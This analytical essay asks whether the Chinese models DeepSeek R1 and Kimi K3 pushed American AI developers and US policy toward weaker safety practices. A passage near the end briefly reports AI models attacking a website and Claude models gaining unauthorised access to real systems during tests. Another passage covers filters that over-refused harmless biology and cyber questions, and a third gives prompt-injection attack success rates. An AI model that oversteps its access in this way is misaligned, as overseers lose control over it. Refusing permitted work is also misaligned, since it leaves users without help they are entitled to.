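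Politicians in both parties were already talking about an AI race with China before R1. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, though he also called for safeguards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios column about private conversations with senior Biden officials. The columnists wrote that the officials worried about ethics and jobs, but that "every conversation" of this kind came back to China.

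 In their account, the officials calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting ahead.

The companies' positions also predated R1. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that AI rules should come from Washington rather than a patchwork of states. Lehane wrote that his March proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, except for the copyright proposal, which updated it. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint a week before R1. Meta had argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that American open models needed to succeed over Chinese ones. Anthropic cited its own 2024 case for regulation when it asked for mandatory testing. All three companies added R1 to arguments they were already making, as the continuity reading predicts.

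Altman's views on regulation changed. In May 2023 he suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. At another hearing two years later, he wanted rules that would not slow OpenAI down. R1 came out between the two hearings, but OpenAI had already begun to resist binding rules by the summer of 2024, when it campaigned against SB 1047.

Like OpenAI, Google and IBM asked the White House to override state AI laws, and Google did so without mentioning DeepSeek. This rough comparison suggests that OpenAI would probably have made the same request if R1 had never existed, though with a less vivid example. A vivid example can still influence undecided politicians, and public speeches and submissions would not reveal that influence.

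R1 more plausibly influenced the government's attitude to open models. The Action Plan encouraged American companies to release them, partly for their "geostrategic value". Semafor reported that American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's model had disturbed US officials, which gave them a reason to want an American alternative. But R1 was not the only cause, because in July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights.

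The government's testing of Chinese models has the clearest link to DeepSeek. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, as Anthropic had asked, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Action Plan gave the center the job of evaluating Chinese models, and in September the center published results from its tests of the updated R1. DeepSeek thus gave the US government a reason to do more safety testing, although the tests placed no new obligations on American developers.

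## The same test repeated: Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, almost 18 months after R1, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another Chinese model close to the best American ones. If a close rival makes American developers less careful, the changes people feared in 2025 should have followed K3 as well. R1 came out on the day a US president took office, and a $500 billion data-centre project was announced the next day. These and most other confounders from January 2025 did not recur with K3, so a change that followed both releases would be harder to put down to coincidence.

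A second case can't remove every confounder, though. American developers were racing each other in both years, so a company that hurried after K3 may still have been reacting to an American competitor.

### Almost as good, but no bargain

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Taboga reports that it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of reasoning, coding and knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot published the weights 11 days later,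 on 27 July, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

K3 was in one way more of a surprise than R1, because DeepSeek had previewed R1 two months before releasing it. Many observers, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested it would happen in early 2027 (Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*).

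The main difference from R1 was the price. The table gives Taboga's figures, including the cost of running every test in the index on each model.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of all the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
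| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $2 / $6 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 was the slowest model in the table and wrote about 130 million tokens in the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. The extra tokens offset part of its price advantage, leaving it 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. R1's price per token, by comparison, had been about one twenty-seventh of o1's. K3 therefore helps to show how a strong Chinese competitor affects American companies when it doesn't also undercut them drastically.

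By contrast, DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, cost only $0.87 per million output tokens, less than half of R1's launch price. But that month the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Gordon writes that V4 did not shock markets "quite as much" as DeepSeek's earlier model. By then people were used to cheap Chinese models, so a low price alone was no longer startling. This is evidence about investors, but it doesn't show how American developers reacted to V4.

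### Two similar falls in share prices

Taboga compares share prices around the two releases. For R1 he measures the change between the closes on 24 and 27 January 2025, and for K3 between the closes on 15 and 17 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at either time, but by 2026 people could bet on their future share prices through contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges.

| | R1 | K3 |
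|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost most. R1 suggested that good models might need fewer chips, so chipmakers lost most. K3 came with no such claim, and Taboga reads it as news that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at the going price, which was worst for Chinese companies selling similar models. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 was released.

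He warns that none of these figures is an estimate of a release's effect. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the K3 period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so they are not even upper limits on the effects of the releases.

With that caution, the Alphabet and Meta rows are the most relevant to safety, because those two companies build models. Both did worse around K3 than around R1. If investors were right, K3 put at least as much pressure on American developers as R1 had, even though it caused less alarm about chips. A weak response to K3 would then be hard to explain by saying K3 was a minor event.

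### Claude Opus 5 came eight days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models within days. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but he found no public evidence of this.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz supported the idea that Chinese releases hasten American ones, recalling that R1 had forced other companies to show their models' reasoning and to "accelerate release of various models and features". The claim about showing reasoning is well supported, but the 2025 launch dates show releases moving up by a few days at most.

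Anthropic was working on Opus 5 before K3 launched. The day after the launch, Axios listed Opus 5 among the systems American companies were already building. According to a timeline by the software vendor EvoLink, an unannounced model called Honeycomb had briefly appeared in the coding tool Cursor on 8 or 9 July. In *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?*, posted before K3's launch, Valletta Software guessed that Honeycomb was the next Opus model, but noted that companies sometimes test a model with partners and never release it. Both sources are blog posts about leaks and deserve limited trust, although Valletta's guess was right.

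The release schedule also makes K3 unnecessary as an explanation. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The gaps between those launches were 12 and 21 days, and Opus 5 followed after another 24. In Segreto's count of releases, Anthropic's average gap in 2026 was 29 days, which would have put the next launch on 29 July. If a company launches a model every 29 days, the chance that one falls in any given period of eight days is

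8 / 29 ≈ 28%

So Anthropic would launch something this soon after K3 by chance more than a quarter of the time. The seven developers in Segreto's count had a combined average of eight days between releases, so at least one of them was likely to release something soon after K3 anyway.

K3 could still have brought the launch forward by a few days, so the question is whether safety work suffered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated the day of the launch, describes a lot of work that could not have fitted into eight days. Staff and outside customers had tried early versions. Anthropic had used AI to summarise more than a million of the model's training transcripts to look for bad behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested early versions on simulated attacks against company networks.

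Anthropic launched Opus 5 without results from a live bug bounty, which it had reported for earlier models. In the bounty, people earn rewards for tricking the model with hidden instructions. It was "still being set up", and Anthropic promised to add the results later. This delay is a small loss of care, but it probably mattered little, because other tests of the same weakness went well. In one, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

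Anthropic kept Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8, although K3's output price was 40% lower. But OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July, partly because of Chinese open models.

### The argument that American safeguards were a handicap

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's "AI czar" and still advised the White House, responded to K3 within a day. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). That weekend he criticised the companies' own safeguards, posting, "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness." He also singled out Anthropic for criticism (Fortune, 2026).

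The complaint had some substance in cybersecurity, where refusals by American models could give security teams a reason to try Chinese ones. Closed American models had refused to analyse certain cyberattacks, while Chinese open models did that sort of work, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI*, which summarises a newspaper report.

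But Sacks had held this view before K3. In early June he said on television that the country could lose the race if it created "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put America's lead at only six to nine months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). At the end of June he objected to limits on who could use the most advanced American models (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). K3 gave him a new example to support a position he already held, much as R1 had done for OpenAI and Meta.

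### Who loosened what

Anthropic and OpenAI did loosen some safeguards in the seven weeks after K3.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic lets people use Opus 5 to look for security flaws in source code, which it blocks on Fable 5 | To help programmers write safer code |
| 7 August | Anthropic's biology filter on Fable 5 steps in about 85% less often | To stop blocking harmless questions |
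| 10 August | OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a model with few cyber restrictions | To help defenders prepare for attacks by AI |
| 1 September | Anthropic's cyber filter on Fable 5.1 steps in roughly 60% less often for some users | To interrupt users less |

The change for Opus 5 came soonest after K3 and applied to all the model's users. Anthropic lets them use it to search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches for flaws in binaries, the finished programs made from that text. It draws this distinction because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic also still blocks writing exploits, which are programs that make use of a flaw (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*).

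The distinction is sensible, but a lot of software is open source, so attackers can read its code too. Opus 5 was also very good at finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, it found a flaw in 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its hacking and biological abilities. Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Given known crashes in an old version of Firefox, Opus 5 wrote a full working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and only 22 for Opus 4.8.

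Whether this counts as erosion depends on the baseline. The filter is looser than the one on Fable 5, which was Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic says it is stricter than the one on Opus 4.8, the model Opus 5 replaced, for a narrow range of cyber tasks.

K3's own abilities make the coincidence more suggestive. In early tests it found 23 of 26 known flaws, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global. British and American government testers, whose assessment included exploit development, found K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap in cyber abilities at about six months. Anthropic thus opened up flaw-finding, where K3 was already strong, and kept blocking exploit development, where K3 was weaker, as a company reasoning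 from marginal risk would.

Anthropic did not give that reason, however, and the timing makes it less likely. The company would have had only eight days to redesign, retrain and test the filter. It had also told Axios in June, before K3, that it was starting with cautious safeguards and working to improve them (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

The biology change has a similar history. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost every biology question blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A user who asked about a lab result was switched to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

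A filter that intervenes 85% less often may still stop as many dangerous requests. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one stops 150. Those 150 might include all 20 dangerous requests, or only 12. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful content, but it announced only the fall in interventions. Without knowing how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether protection got weaker.

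Ordinary competition for customers played a part in these changes. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. A developer that loses customers over a safeguard has a strong reason to relax it, whether those customers go to an American or a Chinese competitor.

OpenAI was more selective and let only vetted defenders use its new GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next flagship, Astra, because tests showed that it had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The delay came within a month of K3's release, although R1 had supposedly pushed OpenAI to hurry.

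### The government kept its review and left out open models

The largest retreat from mandatory testing happened before K3. In May the White House scrapped a draft order that would have required 90 days of testing before a model's release. On 2 June Trump signed a milder order asking companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release (The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*).

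The administration finished the details of the review in early August, less than three weeks after K3's release. It kept the review, which Sacks might have preferred to drop, but covered only closed models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It did not publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

K3 may have influenced that exemption, because a voluntary scheme would not bind a company in Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a different motive in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The administration had also favoured open models since its Action Plan of July 2025. Whatever the cause, exempting open models is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall them once they are released, whereas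 a company can still withdraw the models that the government does review.

Officials were tougher on Moonshot. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of building K3 by distilling Fable 5, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Experts doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). As with R1, some of the American reaction was aimed at China and placed no new duty on American developers.

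### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July Nvidia and a large group of other American technology companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Taboga reports that most American AI developers signed it. The signatories warned that if open models were restricted, American businesses would lose access to cheap models, domestic suppliers would face less competition, and AI might spread more slowly.

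A week earlier, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, had said that the heads of American AI companies were lobbying Washington against open-weight models because they saw the models as a threat. Either he was wrong about some of these executives, or they found it awkward to oppose openness in public. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* noted that the letter "manages not to mention China at all", although K3 had prompted the debate.

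Signing a letter requires little of a company. Meta then released open models in August and October, the second of them large, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest models closed. K3 led the companies to agree on what the law should allow, but only Meta clearly changed what it released.

K3's own weights seem to have posed limited immediate danger. Semafor judged that Chinese open models were not yet capable enough to do much damage, even without safeguards. The government tests of K3's hacking skills support that view for cybersecurity, at least in summer 2026.

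### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, two months after K3, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower AI development. If the simplest version of the erosion reading were right, a close Chinese rival should have led these heads of three American developers to say the opposite.

A call for everyone to slow down is consistent with the race model, in which no company wants to slow down alone. Critics raised the same problem with China, which they said would win if American companies slowed down. Such a call is therefore weaker evidence of a company's intentions than what the company gives up on its own.

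Anthropic did delay some of its own work. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

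The training delay probably had a tiny effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. This small estimate is plausible because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay and its competitors did not stop. The extra weeks may do more for the safety of Anthropic's own next model, which the estimate does not measure.

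The small number also weakens the objection about China. If the American lead was six months, the low end of Sacks's estimate in June, a six-week delay at one company would use up at most a quarter of that company's lead, and another American developer could stay ahead in the meantime. The objection is stronger against a long pause by all American developers, and K3 strengthened it further by arriving about six months earlier than many people expected.

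### How far the two cases can be compared

The models were far more dangerous in 2026. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its best models could not yet cause severe harm even without safeguards. By August 2026, Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help towards a biological weapon. Cutting a test on a model like that risks much more than cutting one did in early 2025.

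AI safety incidents were also becoming public. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked the website Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and five days later the British institute reported another (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to the risk in *AISN #81*.

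The government had also become more willing to intervene. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, which briefly cut off users abroad. The Center for American Progress called the move unprecedented. Later that month, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to only a few companies as part of its dealings with the government (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026)). In January 2025, by contrast, Trump had just revoked the main federal order on AI safety.

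In early 2025 politics favoured less caution, which could make R1 look more harmful than it was. But in the summer of 2026 incidents and government controls favoured more caution, which could hide harm done by K3. Astra's delay therefore doesn't prove that competition had stopped mattering at OpenAI, because the delay might have been longer without K3.

Launch dates are easier to compare than policy, because in both years there is evidence of what a company was already about to release when the Chinese model appeared. Outside testers already had the model that followed soonest, which was o3-mini in 2025 and Opus 5 in 2026.

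After K3, companies mostly relaxed filters, which don't delay a launch once they exist, and two of them accepted delays to important models. A race to launch first should mainly weaken the precautions that do delay launches, so this pattern is more consistent with pressure from customers who disliked being refused than with a rush to beat Moonshot.
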